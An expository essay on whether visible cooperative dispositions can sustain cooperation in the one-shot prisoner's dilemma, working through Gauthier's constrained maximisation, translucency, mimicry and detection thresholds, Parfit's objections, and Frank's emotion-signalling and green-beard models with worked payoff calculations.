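# Visible cooperative dispositions: recognition, deception and the stability of cooperation

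## The question and the game used to study it

A visible cooperative disposition is a lasting tendency to cooperate with other cooperators, which they can detect before choosing how to act. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists study these dispositions because they might support cooperation without courts, contracts or any prospect of meeting again.

Suppose two stamp collectors in different countries agree by letter to swap stamps, and each values the other's stamp more than their own. Neither can sue, they have no mutual acquaintances, and they will never trade again. Either could post an empty envelope and end up with both stamps. Each would gladly trade with an honest partner but with nobody else, so each wants to know whether the other is honest. Each also has a reason to seem honest, whether or not they are.

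### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists model the swap as a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (post the stamp) or to defect (post the empty envelope). The payoffs, which stay the same in all the worked examples, are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 for each | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
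| **Player defects** | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 for each |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore the better reply to either move, and a player can see this from her own payoffs alone. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The deviation gain is the 2 points a player adds by defecting while everyone else cooperates.

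The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation and in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. In a repeated game, a player can punish a defection by defecting in a later round. The stamp collectors meet only once, which removes the threat of future punishment and isolates the effect of visibility.

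Letting the players move in turn does not help. Suppose the buyer of a car has paid and the seller still holds the title. The seller gets 5 by keeping it and 3 by handing it over, and a buyer who foresees this will not pay. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described two farmers in the same position. Neither helps with the other's harvest because neither expects the other to return the favor, and both lose their crops.

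### What a visible disposition changes

A disposition here determines how an agent will act toward each kind of partner. Game theorists call it the agent's type, which *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines more broadly as a variable that summarises private information. A conditional cooperator cooperates with partners it believes are cooperators and defects against the rest. A defector defects whenever doing so benefits it, whatever it has said or shown.

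Suppose that everyone recognises everyone else's type. Two conditional cooperators who meet get 3 each. When a defector meets anyone, both players get 1, because both defect. If a share *c* of the population consists of conditional cooperators, each of them averages 3*c* + 1(1 − *c*), or 1 + 2*c*, while a defector averages 1, so conditional cooperators do better than defectors however rare they are.

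The argument for defecting still holds, because defecting gives a player a higher payoff once the partner's move is fixed. But that move now depends on what kind of agent the player is, and partners defect against a player who would defect at the last moment.

The same fact benefits a mimic, a defector that displays the signs of a cooperator. Suppose one mimic is among conditional cooperators who always recognise one another, and it passes for one of them with probability *q*. It gets 5 when it passes and 1 when it fails, so on average it gets 1 + 4*q*. The cooperators around it get 3, so the mimic does better than they do when *q* exceeds one half. A mimic that passes nine times in ten gets 4.6 on average. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, treat this as the weak point of theories in which non-selfish preferences survive because others can see them.

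Mimicry does not grow without limit, though, because people check. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, compares the situation to poker, with mimicry as the bluff. If everyone who looks honest is honest, checking is a waste of effort. If nobody checks, mimicry is free. In Fearon's model a check is worth making once the share of mimics among those who look honest exceeds a threshold:

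cost of a check ÷ (loss from missing a mimic × chance that a check catches one)

In the payoff table, a conditional cooperator who misses a mimic gets 0 instead of 1, so she loses 1. If checking lowers her payoff by 0.1 and catches half of all mimics, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20%. People check more when the share of mimics is above the threshold, which makes mimicry less attractive, and check less when it is below, which lets mimics return. As long as people check some apparent cooperators but not all, the share of mimics settles at the threshold. Oddly, that share depends on how much the targets stand to lose, not on how much mimics gain by passing. The result doesn't hold when potential mimics are so few or do so little harm that nobody checks. It can also fail when checks are inaccurate and mimics gain a lot by passing, because people may then check everyone and still face many mimics.

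### Dispositions, intentions and records

"Visible" can apply to different things, and the difference matters for what an observer may conclude.

One thing others may be able to see is a person's standing disposition itself. David Gauthier, the philosopher who emphasized this possibility most, thought people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

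A present intention to cooperate is weaker than a disposition to cooperate. The car seller may sincerely intend to hand over the title while the buyer counts out the money, but once he has the money he also has a reason to change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for proposals in which players respond to each other's visible intentions, since it is unclear why anyone would carry out an intention when they would gain by ignoring it. A buyer who could see the seller's intention perfectly would still need to know whether the seller is disposed to keep to it.

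Players may instead see a record of past acts. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models players who each see a few of their partner's past moves against other people. Such records shape an agent's reputation, which is what others believe about its type because of its known past conduct. But a record is only evidence of a type, since a defector may build a good one if it has enough to gain later.

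An agent with an honestly earned record of cooperation may still be less cooperative than it appears. In *The problem of opportunity*, Goodman (2023) distinguishes an agent's behaviour from its type and its appearance, and argues that people may cooperate only because they have had no good chance to defect. His example is a version of the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to share with another. Players often give away a substantial part. Dana and colleagues added an option to pay 10% of the money and leave quietly, so that the other person never learned of the game. Goodman reports that just under half of the players took it. At least some of these players would have looked generous in the ordinary version, and an observer who had only that record would have misjudged them.

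### Talk, costly signals and signs that are hard to fake

The easiest way to show a disposition is to announce it. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an employer with one demanding job and one undemanding job, and an applicant who would be happy only in the job that suits her ability. She has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she would want it whatever her ability, a less able applicant would make the same claim as an able one, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

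A promise to cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is like the second case. Conditional cooperators and defectors both want the partner to cooperate, so both will promise. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) shows more generally that if the sender always wants the same response, no equilibrium of the game has informative messages. This result assumes that agents lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than the theory implies.

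A costly signal uses up something of value. Education, the standard example, signals ability only because abler workers find it easier. Sobel treats this link between type and cost as the key condition for signals that separate one type from another. The condition is demanding in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that an agent whom others disbelieve ends up in mutual defection. Being believed then raises a conditional cooperator's payoff from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, and a mimic's from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. If the signal costs everyone the same, mimics will send it whenever cooperators would. To keep mimics out, the signal has to cost them more than 4 while costing cooperators less than 2. Cooperators still bear their own cost, so one whose signal costs 1.5 keeps only 1.5 of her payoff of 3.

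A sign that is hard to fake works differently, because a mimic would accept its drawbacks but cannot produce it at will. Sobel's category of verifiable information covers the pure case, in which each type has a signal that no other type can send. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, proposed blushing as an example of a hard-to-fake sign. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a person who is known to blush gains when a deal requires trust. A computer program can give a more exact sign of this kind by letting its partner read its source code.

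It is much less clear whether any human sign is impossible to fake. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, whom Heller and Mohlin quote, object that facial signals and their link to feelings are products of evolution. If false signals benefit the people who send them, evolution should favour them too, so a theory of cooperation cannot just assume that mimicry is impossible.

### Exclusion and exploitation

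Exploitation means defecting against a partner who cooperates, which gives the defector a payoff of 5 and the cooperator 0. Exclusion means refusing to deal, or to cooperate, with an agent judged to be a defector. Better recognition helps cooperators by letting them exclude defectors, while a better false appearance helps mimics exploit cooperators. A population can easily have a lot of both exploitation and exclusion.

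Refusing to play with a mimic deters mimicry less than defecting against it does, because refusal leaves the mimic better off. If a conditional cooperator spots a mimic and defects, both receive 1. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the optional prisoner's dilemma, she can also walk away, and both then receive a payoff somewhere between 1 and 3. If that payoff is 2, both do better than under mutual defection. The mimic's expected payoff rises from 1 + 4*q* to 2 + 3*q*, and mimicry becomes advantageous once the mimic passes more than a third of the time.

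Cooperators also make mistakes about one another. If one mistakes an honest partner for a cheat and defects, while the partner judges correctly and cooperates, the partner gets 0, just as she would against a mimic. A test that catches more cheats by making players more suspicious of everyone may therefore leave honest players no better off.

### When a trait is stable

Most of the theory is about whether cooperation is stable in a population. A trait is stable, in the weak sense that Heller and Mohlin use, if a small group of newcomers who behave differently earns no more than those already there. The idea applies to genes and to habits that people copy from whoever is doing well.

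A population that cooperates with everyone is unstable, because a rare defector earns 5 while the others earn 3. A population of defectors is stable against newcomers who cooperate with everyone, because those newcomers earn 0. It is not stable against conditional cooperators who recognise one another, because they earn 1 against defectors, as the defectors themselves do, and 3 when they occasionally meet each other. A population of conditional cooperators is stable against defectors it can recognise, who earn 1, but not against mimics who pass as conditional cooperators more than half the time.

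Stability requires only that newcomers earn no more than the incumbents, so newcomers who earn the same can remain. Newcomers who cooperate with everyone earn 3 among conditional cooperators, as the incumbents do. If their share drifts above half of the population, even an undisguised defector does better than the cooperators, because it meets enough partners who never defect. Stability against a small invasion therefore does not guarantee that cooperation lasts, and it does not explain how a population came to cooperate.

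### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish what would follow for a rational agent if others could read its disposition, but finding out how well they can read it requires empirical evidence.

Evolutionary and reputation models give exact conditions under which cooperation survives and make explicit assumptions that a verbal argument can hide, but their results depend on those assumptions. Heller and Mohlin criticise earlier models for treating the visibility of preferences as fixed, arguing that the ability to read and conceal preferences should evolve too. Proofs about programs that read each other's code are certain for the programs they describe, but they apply to real agents only to the extent that the displayed code is the code that runs and the partner can work out what it will do.

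Experiments with people can measure recognition directly by comparing participants' guesses with what their partners then did. But Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) point out that much of the evidence for accurate social judgment comes from situations with little incentive to deceive, where judgment would be expected to look best. Payoffs alone can also be misleading evidence of recognition. In experiments by Orbell and Dawes, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who intended to cooperate did better when players could decline to play. The statistical analysis suggested that this was because they expected others to be like themselves and so chose to play, not because they had recognized who would cooperate.

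Outside the laboratory, the stakes are real and the cheats are practised, but observers miss the cheats who succeed. Fearon gives the example of under-age drinkers with false identity cards. An observer may know how many were caught, but not how many own such cards. If few were caught, mimicry could be rare or it could work very well.

In experiments with AI agents, a researcher can run the same agent many times against different partners and can sometimes show one agent the other's instructions or code, which nobody can do with people. The results are specific to the models and instructions tested, and later models may be better at judging their partners, deceiving them, or both.

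## The philosophical argument that a visible cooperative disposition pays

In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a character called the Foole holds that a person has no reason to keep an agreement once she would gain more by breaking it. In reply, the philosopher David Gauthier accepted the Foole's premise that a rational person maximises her expected utility, but argued that this gives her reason to become someone who keeps agreements. The best-known version of his argument is in chapter 6 of *Morals by Agreement* (Gauthier 1986).

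The argument compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever brings him the most, given what he expects others to do. He always defects in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser keeps to a joint plan when she expects her partners to keep to it, even though she would gain by breaking it. When she takes her partners for straightforward maximisers, she acts as they do.

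She is therefore a conditional cooperator who also requires the plan to be close to a fair bargain. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, explains why Gauthier added this requirement. If people knew that she would accept any deal slightly better than no cooperation, they would never offer her more. The requirement makes no difference in the stamp swap, where cooperation gives both players 3.

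### Full transparency

Gauthier argues that straightforward maximisers do worse than constrained maximisers if others can see their disposition. Suppose half of the population is constrained. A constrained maximiser gets 3 from that half and 1 from the rest, an average of 2. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 from everybody, because constrained maximisers see what he is and defect. The argument for straightforward maximisation that Gauthier thinks is mistaken assumes that partners would treat a person the same way whatever his disposition. On that assumption, a straightforward maximiser would get 5 from the constrained half and 1 from the rest, an average of 3.

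With full transparency, then, constrained maximisers, however rare, do better than straightforward maximisers, just as conditional cooperators do when everyone recognises everyone else's type. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, points out that this assumes that these are the only dispositions worth considering and that everyone's disposition is visible. Gauthier himself saw the problem with the second assumption, since a straightforward maximiser who passed as a constrained one could still get the payoff of 5.

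### Translucency and the condition for constraint to pay

Gauthier's more realistic case makes people translucent instead of transparent, and he describes it with three probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser who does recognise her, so that he exploits her.
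- *r* is the chance that a randomly chosen person is constrained.

He sets the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the victim's payoff at 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u″* and mutual defection *u′*. Dividing the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 5 puts them on this scale, with *u″* = 0.6 and *u′* = 0.2.

A constrained maximiser can expect *u′* unless something better or worse happens. With probability *rp* she meets a fellow constrained maximiser and they cooperate, which adds *u″* − *u′*. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* she meets a straightforward maximiser who exploits her, and she loses *u′*. Her expected payoff is

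*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from *u′*. With probability *rq* he meets a constrained maximiser and exploits her, which adds 1 − *u′*, so he expects

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

Subtracting *u′* from both and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition, which Esmaeili reproduces from his text. Constraint pays if and only if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

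The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the gain from cooperating. With the common payoffs, it is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2. The second term reflects the harm that straightforward maximisers do to constrained ones, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

| Share constrained (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Highest *q* at which constraint can pay, if *p* = 1 |
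|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 49% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 20% | 4 | 25% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 15% |

Take *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, a ratio of 4. With the original payoffs, if half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser averages 1.7 and a straightforward one 1.4. If only a tenth is constrained, the averages are 0.98 and 1.08, and the constrained maximiser does worse than if she had never cooperated with anyone.

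An earlier version of the argument, in Gauthier's article "Reason and Maximization", did not allow for this loss. He reasoned that a constrained maximiser must expect more than a straightforward maximiser because only the constrained maximiser has some chance of making and carrying out an agreement. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, points out that some chance is not enough, because the gains from cooperation must make up for occasional exploitation. If a constrained maximiser gets 0 when she fails to detect a cheat and the cooperative payoff when she succeeds, her chance of detection times the cooperative payoff must exceed the payoff from mutual defection. With the common payoffs, that chance must exceed one third. The later condition is stricter because it also counts what straightforward maximisers gain when they pass undetected.

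### How good does recognition have to be?

Translucency requires only that people read others better than chance, which is not enough to meet Gauthier's condition. Suppose that each constrained maximiser judges any partner's type correctly with the same probability *a*, and that two partners' judgments are independent. Two constrained maximisers cooperate only if both judge correctly, so *p* = *a*². A straightforward maximiser always defects, so he exploits a constrained maximiser whenever she misjudges him, and *q* = 1 − *a*. At 70% accuracy, *p*/*q* is 0.49 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.6. Gauthier's condition fails below 2, however many people are constrained, so it can hold only when accuracy is above about 73%.

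But Gauthier's calculation omits one kind of mistake. A constrained maximiser who takes another for a cheat will defect. If the other has correctly recognised her as a constrained maximiser and so cooperates, she exploits an honest partner by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds these accidents to the model and examines what values the translucency parameters can take.

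Including the accidents strengthens Gauthier's case under the common payoffs. His formula treats every failure of mutual recognition as mutual defection, which gives the pair 2 points in total, whereas a one-sided mistake gives them 5. With accidents included, two constrained maximisers who meet will each average 1 + 3*a* − *a*² points, instead of 1 + 2*a*². At 70% accuracy that is 2.61 instead of 1.98, and constraint now gives the higher expected score once about 42% of the population is constrained. The lowest accuracy at which it can do so falls from 73% to 63%. Including the accidents would weaken his case in a prisoner's dilemma where *u′* is above one half, because a one-sided defection then gives the pair less than mutual defection does.

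These figures are based on the assumption that accuracy is fixed and the same for both types. Gauthier thought that people could improve it. According to Esmaeili, he argued that if constraint looks irrational because a person cannot tell the sincere from the insincere, her failure to develop that ability is irrational, not the constraint. This is a fair reply about the people doing the judging, but the people they judge can also practise appearing sincere.

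### Choosing a disposition while others choose theirs

The formula takes *r* as given, which Mintoff presents as an inconsistency in Gauthier's argument. Gauthier distinguishes parametric choice, in which a person treats her surroundings as fixed, from strategic choice, in which she must allow for others responding to what they expect of her. He treats the decision to cooperate as strategic, but when he asks which disposition to adopt, he assumes a fixed probability that the other person is constrained, as if only one person were choosing.

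Franssen similarly concludes that the argument covers only a single rational actor who enters a population of rule-followers who are not rational actors. He finds that when two rational actors confront each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

It helps to write out the choice of dispositions as a game of its own. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, the player's average payoffs in Gauthier's model are these:

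| | Partner is constrained | Partner is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is constrained** | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| **Player is straightforward** | 1.8 | 1 |

This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does best by matching the other. If both are constrained, neither gains by changing, and the same is true if both are straightforward. This supports Gauthier's claim that a population of constrained maximisers would be rationally stable, but it also means that a population of straightforward maximisers can be stable. A player should choose constraint if she thinks her partner is more than 20% likely to do so. That is a low threshold, but her partner's choice depends in turn on what he expects of her.

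On Mintoff's reconstruction, Gauthier would answer that nobody literally chooses a disposition, and that the choice is a device for asking which disposition it is rational to have. Mintoff replies that the difficulty returns, because the value of having a disposition still depends on which dispositions others have. The objection does little to weaken the claim that constraint pays where it is already common. It is a much bigger problem for the claim that reason alone would lead a group of straightforward maximisers to become constrained. Heath adds that Gauthier never specifies how they would do so.

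Heath also thinks the players need to know more than Gauthier suggests. They must be able to detect each other's dispositions, and how well each can do this must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Suppose a constrained maximiser rightly recognises her partner as constrained but wrongly believes that he is a poor judge of character. She expects him to take her for a cheat and defect, so she defects. They fail to cooperate even though both are constrained maximisers and each has correctly recognised the other's disposition.

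Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximiser creates a problem even for two players who are perfectly transparent to each other. Each cooperates if they expect the other to cooperate. Knowing this does not allow either to conclude that the other will cooperate, so each may wait for the other indefinitely. Mintoff lists several philosophers who raised this problem, including Smith (1991), in *Deriving Morality from Rationality*.

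It would be circular to repair the definition by saying that a constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximiser, because nobody can tell who belongs to the group without already knowing who belongs to it. The philosopher Richmond Campbell proposed identifying the group by a different property, a readiness to return cooperation when moving second. The car seller who hands over the title after the buyer has paid has this property, whereas a straightforward maximiser would keep the car. On Campbell's definition, a constrained maximiser has the property and cooperates with those she believes to have it.

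This breaks the circle, since a second mover already knows what the first mover did. But someone could faithfully return favours when moving second and still defect whenever both players move at once. Constrained maximisers would correctly recognise that he has the property Campbell picks out, and he would exploit them.

### Seeming constrained

Hume's "sensible knave" looks constrained but defects whenever nobody would find out. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, grants Gauthier that trustworthy people gain by being admitted to agreements, but says it would be better still to appear trustworthy while remaining purely self-interested. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this. Because they cannot always hide their intentions while negotiating, he argued, they do better on balance by being trustworthy.

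Whether a cooperative disposition pays depends on how translucent people are, and several critics doubted that they are translucent enough. Mintoff cites Sayre-McCord's *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral* (1989) as one discussion of the issue. Some game theorists call the belief that people can reliably signal their strategic dispositions the Transparent Disposition Fallacy.

The knave is also a harder case than the straightforward maximiser of Gauthier's formula, because he need not cheat every time. Suppose that everyone else is constrained and that they always recognise one another. A knave who keeps nine agreements in ten and cheats on the tenth averages 3.2 instead of 3, but he gets only 1 whenever a partner sees through him and defects. He does better than the others only if partners see through him less than one time in eleven, compared with one time in two for a mimic who always cheats.

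So the occasional cheat needs a much better disguise, since he can gain only 0.2 per meeting. But he also has less to disguise, because he behaves like an honest person nine times in ten and may sincerely feel like one. We cannot tell from Gauthier's single figure for *q* which effect matters more.

The sociologist Michael Baurmann, in *Täuschung und Vertrauen* (Deception and Trust), explains why watching someone for longer may not show whether their virtue is real. A deceiver who makes no mistakes acts virtuously whenever anyone can see him, so his observed conduct matches that of an honest person. An observer can therefore treat good conduct as evidence of virtue only by already assuming that the person isn't faking it. If everyone reasons that deception is advantageous, nobody trusts anybody, and neither the virtuous nor the deceivers gain anything. This suspicion also removes the reason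 to become virtuous, which makes the suspicion more justified.

Baurmann sees a solution in the effort and risk that deception involves. A deceiver has to judge whether a whole relationship is worth exploiting, and then whether each apparent golden opportunity is a trap. He also has to fake feelings that are hard to fake. An honest person avoids these difficulties. But Baurmann warns against assuming that they are enough to make deception unprofitable. Spies can keep up a deception for decades, as can a bank clerk who serves dutifully for most of his life before stealing a fortune. Baurmann therefore concludes that whether honesty is the better policy depends on the social setting, a considerably weaker conclusion than Gauthier's.

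### Does a useful disposition make the act rational?

Suppose Gauthier is right that a trustworthy person does better than a knave. She has made an agreement, her partner has done his part, and she could now gain by breaking her word. Gauthier holds that it is rational for her to keep her word, because doing so follows from a disposition that benefits her. Parfit rejects this inference, arguing that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

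His main example involves two transparent people on a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The second person's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and since the first can see this, it is a good bet that the threats will stop. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If acting on a disposition is rational whenever acquiring it was a reasonable bet, the threat-ignorer should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though the bomb will kill them both.

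Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later retreated to the view that a person should act on a disposition only if she still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. Parfit changes the example so that being a threat-ignorer had earlier saved the person's life. The disposition has then done more good than harm, so Gauthier's revised view still requires the person to die for a coconut.

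Parfit suggests that Gauthier could answer the objection by saying that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the person at the time. This resolves the coconut case, but it no longer makes keeping the promise rational. Being trustworthy is useful to her while people are deciding whether to make an agreement with her. Once her partner has done their part, she would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break her word, if she can do so secretly.

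Parfit also does not think it helps to say that a trustworthy person cannot break her word. If the threat-ignorer cannot bring himself to give up the coconut, that may excuse him, but it does not make his death a rational choice.

Gauthier also argued that people would be better off believing his theory of rationality than the standard one, so even the standard theory implies that they should believe his. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that the two theories contradict each other. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, what it implies about which theory to believe gives no support to Gauthier's.

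These are good objections to Gauthier's attempt to refute the Foole. They matter less to whether visible cooperators prosper, because a trustworthy person gets her payoff of 3 whether or not her last step is rational. The point about temporary dispositions does bear on that question, because it means that the car buyer's problem arises for dispositions as well as for intentions. A seller may really be trustworthy when the buyer pays and no longer be so afterwards. Gauthier's *p* and *q* measure how well people read each other when they decide whether to cooperate, so in exchanges where one side performs later, his argument also needs dispositions that last until the agreement has been carried out.

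### When the change of mind is what shows

In Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's theory of games with translucent players, a player who considers switching from cooperation to defection believes that the switch may show, perhaps because she will look guilty, and that her partner may then choose a different move. In ordinary game theory, she assumes that her partner's move will stay the same.

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, apply the theory to a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means giving the other player a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to oneself. Their player intends to cooperate and believes that her partner will cooperate with probability *β*. She also believes that if she switches to defection, her partner will notice with probability *α* and defect in response. Capraro and Halpern prove that cooperating is her best choice exactly when *αβb* ≥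 *c*. If *α* is zero, she should defect, as in the standard theory.

The common payoffs do not split into a fixed cost and a fixed benefit, but the same reasoning works. If she cooperates, she expects 3*β*. If she switches, the chance that her partner cooperates falls to (1 − *α*)*β*, and she expects 1 + 4(1 − *α*)*β*. Cooperating is at least as good when

*α* ≥ (1 + *β*)/(4*β*).

If she is certain that her partner means to cooperate, cooperation is worthwhile only if she believes that a switch to defection would show at least half the time. A mimic among cooperators who always recognise one another breaks even at the same 50% chance of detection. If she puts the chance that her partner will cooperate at *β* = 0.8, the required chance of detection is 56%, and at *β* = 0.5 it is 75%. If she thinks that her partner is less than one-third likely to cooperate, no amount of translucency makes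 cooperation worthwhile.

Capraro and Halpern assume far less than Gauthier did. Players in their model don't have to acquire a lasting disposition or go against their own interest when they act, because a player who believes that her defection would show expects to gain by cooperating. This avoids Parfit's objection, but the model covers only cases where a player's intention to defect shows before her partner has committed himself, which excludes the buyer who has already paid for the car.

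The two researchers also set out to explain why people cooperate in anonymous one-shot experiments. Their model fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and the cost smaller. For further support, they cite experiments in which pictures of watching eyes led people to give more or litter less, perhaps because the eyes made them feel more translucent.

The player's belief need not be true for this purpose, and Capraro and Halpern say that in the laboratory it arguably isn't. People play over computers, where partners can't see their faces, but they bring expectations from everyday life, where a guilty face might give them away. A player who rightly believes that 80% of partners will cooperate, but wrongly believes that her own defection would show, gets 2.4 on average by cooperating when she could have got 4.2 by defecting.

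## Evolutionary models in which cooperators are recognised at a fixed rate

Gauthier asked which disposition a rational person would choose. In an evolutionary model, people instead inherit a disposition or copy it from others, and dispositions that bring higher payoffs become more common. Players no longer have to guess Gauthier's *r*, the share of people who are constrained, because it rises or falls with the payoffs constrained people receive.

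The economist Robert Frank developed the best-known model of this kind in the 1987 paper in which he proposed the blush as a hard-to-fake sign, and then in his book *Passions within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions commit people to acts they would not choose by calculation. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) gives guilt and anger as examples. Guilt can stop a person from cheating when she would gain by it, and anger can drive her to punish a cheat when she would do better to let the matter go. These feelings put her at a disadvantage each time, but they may benefit her overall if others can see what sort of person she is.

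Such a sign must have existed before anyone was reading it. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) describes how Frank thinks this could have happened. The emotions may first have evolved to control impulses, by helping people give up a small gain now for a larger one later. They produced visible signs as a side effect, and observers learned what the signs meant. Natural selection refined the signs for communication only after that.

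### Frank's three cases

Frank compares three situations that differ only in how easily people can tell cooperators from defectors. His cooperators always cooperate with their partners, and protect themselves by choosing who those partners are.

In the first case nobody can tell the types apart, so everyone meets at random. If a share *c* of the population cooperates, a cooperator's average payoff is 3*c* and a defector's is 1 + 4*c*. Defectors earn more at every value of *c*, so cooperators die out.

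In the second case, everyone can see each other's type without effort. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, imagines that every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cooperators then deal only with each other and get 3, while defectors have only each other to deal with and get 1. This time the defectors die out. Cooperators do even better here than the conditional cooperators who met partners at random and averaged 1 + 2*c*, because they are never paired with a defector.

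In the third case, cooperators can identify each other only if they pay for scrutiny. In an exercise in *Explaining Tastes*, a chapter of the teacher's manual for Frank's microeconomics textbook, they do this by buying special goggles. Suppose that scrutiny costs 0.75 in the common payoffs. A cooperator who pays finds another cooperator and nets 3 − 0.75, or 2.25, while one who doesn't pay accepts a partner without checking and averages 3*c*. The two payoffs are equal when *c* is 75%.

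When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they check and get 2.25 while defectors get 1, so the share of cooperators grows. Above 75%, cooperators do better without checking, so they stop. Defectors can then exploit them and average more than 4, while cooperators average no more than 3, so the share of cooperators falls. The population therefore stays close to 75% cooperators. It doesn't settle there smoothly, because a defector's average payoff jumps from 1 to 4 when cooperators stop checking.

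At other prices of scrutiny the mix changes:

| Cost of scrutiny | Share of defectors | Cooperator's payoff at that mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| more than 2 | everyone | (no cooperators left) |

The share of defectors equals the cost of checking divided by 3, until that cost reaches 2. Above 2, a cooperator who checks keeps less than the payoff of 1 that defectors get from each other, so cooperators do worse than defectors whatever the mix of the population. As the cost rises, the share of cooperators therefore falls steadily to a third, then drops to zero.

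As in Fearon's model of mimicry, the share of cheats doesn't depend on how much they gain by cheating. If a defector got 50 instead of 5 from exploiting a cooperator, a quarter of the population would still be defectors. But that share is much lower than under Fearon's threshold, which would put the share of mimics at 75% for a perfect check that reduced payoffs by the same amount. In the earlier example, a cooperator who caught a mimic could only defect, which saved her 1. Here she finds an honest partner and gets 3 rather than 0.

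Only the third case can explain why honest and dishonest people might coexist indefinitely. It also assumes that a check never fails once someone makes the effort to carry it out, and that defectors can do nothing to make it fail.

### Green beards and false beards

Biologists had already considered a similar idea. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton imagined a "supergene" that produces a visible feature, the ability to perceive that feature in others, and a particular way of treating those who have it. Richard Dawkins later suggested a green beard as the feature and kindness to other bearded individuals as the treatment. Helping others reduces an individual's own chances of reproducing, but the gene can still spread because the help goes to those who carry the same gene.

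Frank's cooperator, by contrast, benefits personally, because others choose to deal with her. The biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West nonetheless argue that Frank's model relies on an unacknowledged green beard. In *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), Frank describes his proposal as related to the green-beard hypothesis. He was replying to Fehr and Fischbacher's *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), which questioned the hypothesis on experimental grounds.

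The theoretical difficulty is the false beard, a variant that keeps the sign and drops the kindness. Koliofotis points out that two kinds of conduct and two kinds of sign make four possible types:

- cooperators with the honest sign
- defectors with the dishonest sign
- cooperators with the dishonest sign
- defectors with the honest sign

Frank's model contains only cooperators with the honest sign and defectors without it. It leaves out mimics, which are defectors with the sign. While mimics are rare, they would do better than the cooperators around them. As they multiplied, the sign would become less reliable, until cooperators and defectors could not be told apart, as in Frank's first case, and cooperation would disappear.

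Frank thought that defectors would find it hard to acquire the sign because the emotional mechanisms behind it are complex. Heath and Rioux (2018) argue that a false beard can arise more easily from a cooperator that already has the sign and loses only the tendency to cooperate.

Koliofotis defends Frank with what he calls the red-beard explanation, in which a single emotion causes both the sign and the cooperation. For example, sympathy makes a person help and also shows on her face. A mutation that stops her from cooperating does so by removing the sympathy, which also removes the expression, so others can see that she is a defector. The sign can therefore be reliable even if it doesn't reduce the fitness of those who show it and cooperators don't punish anyone who fakes it.

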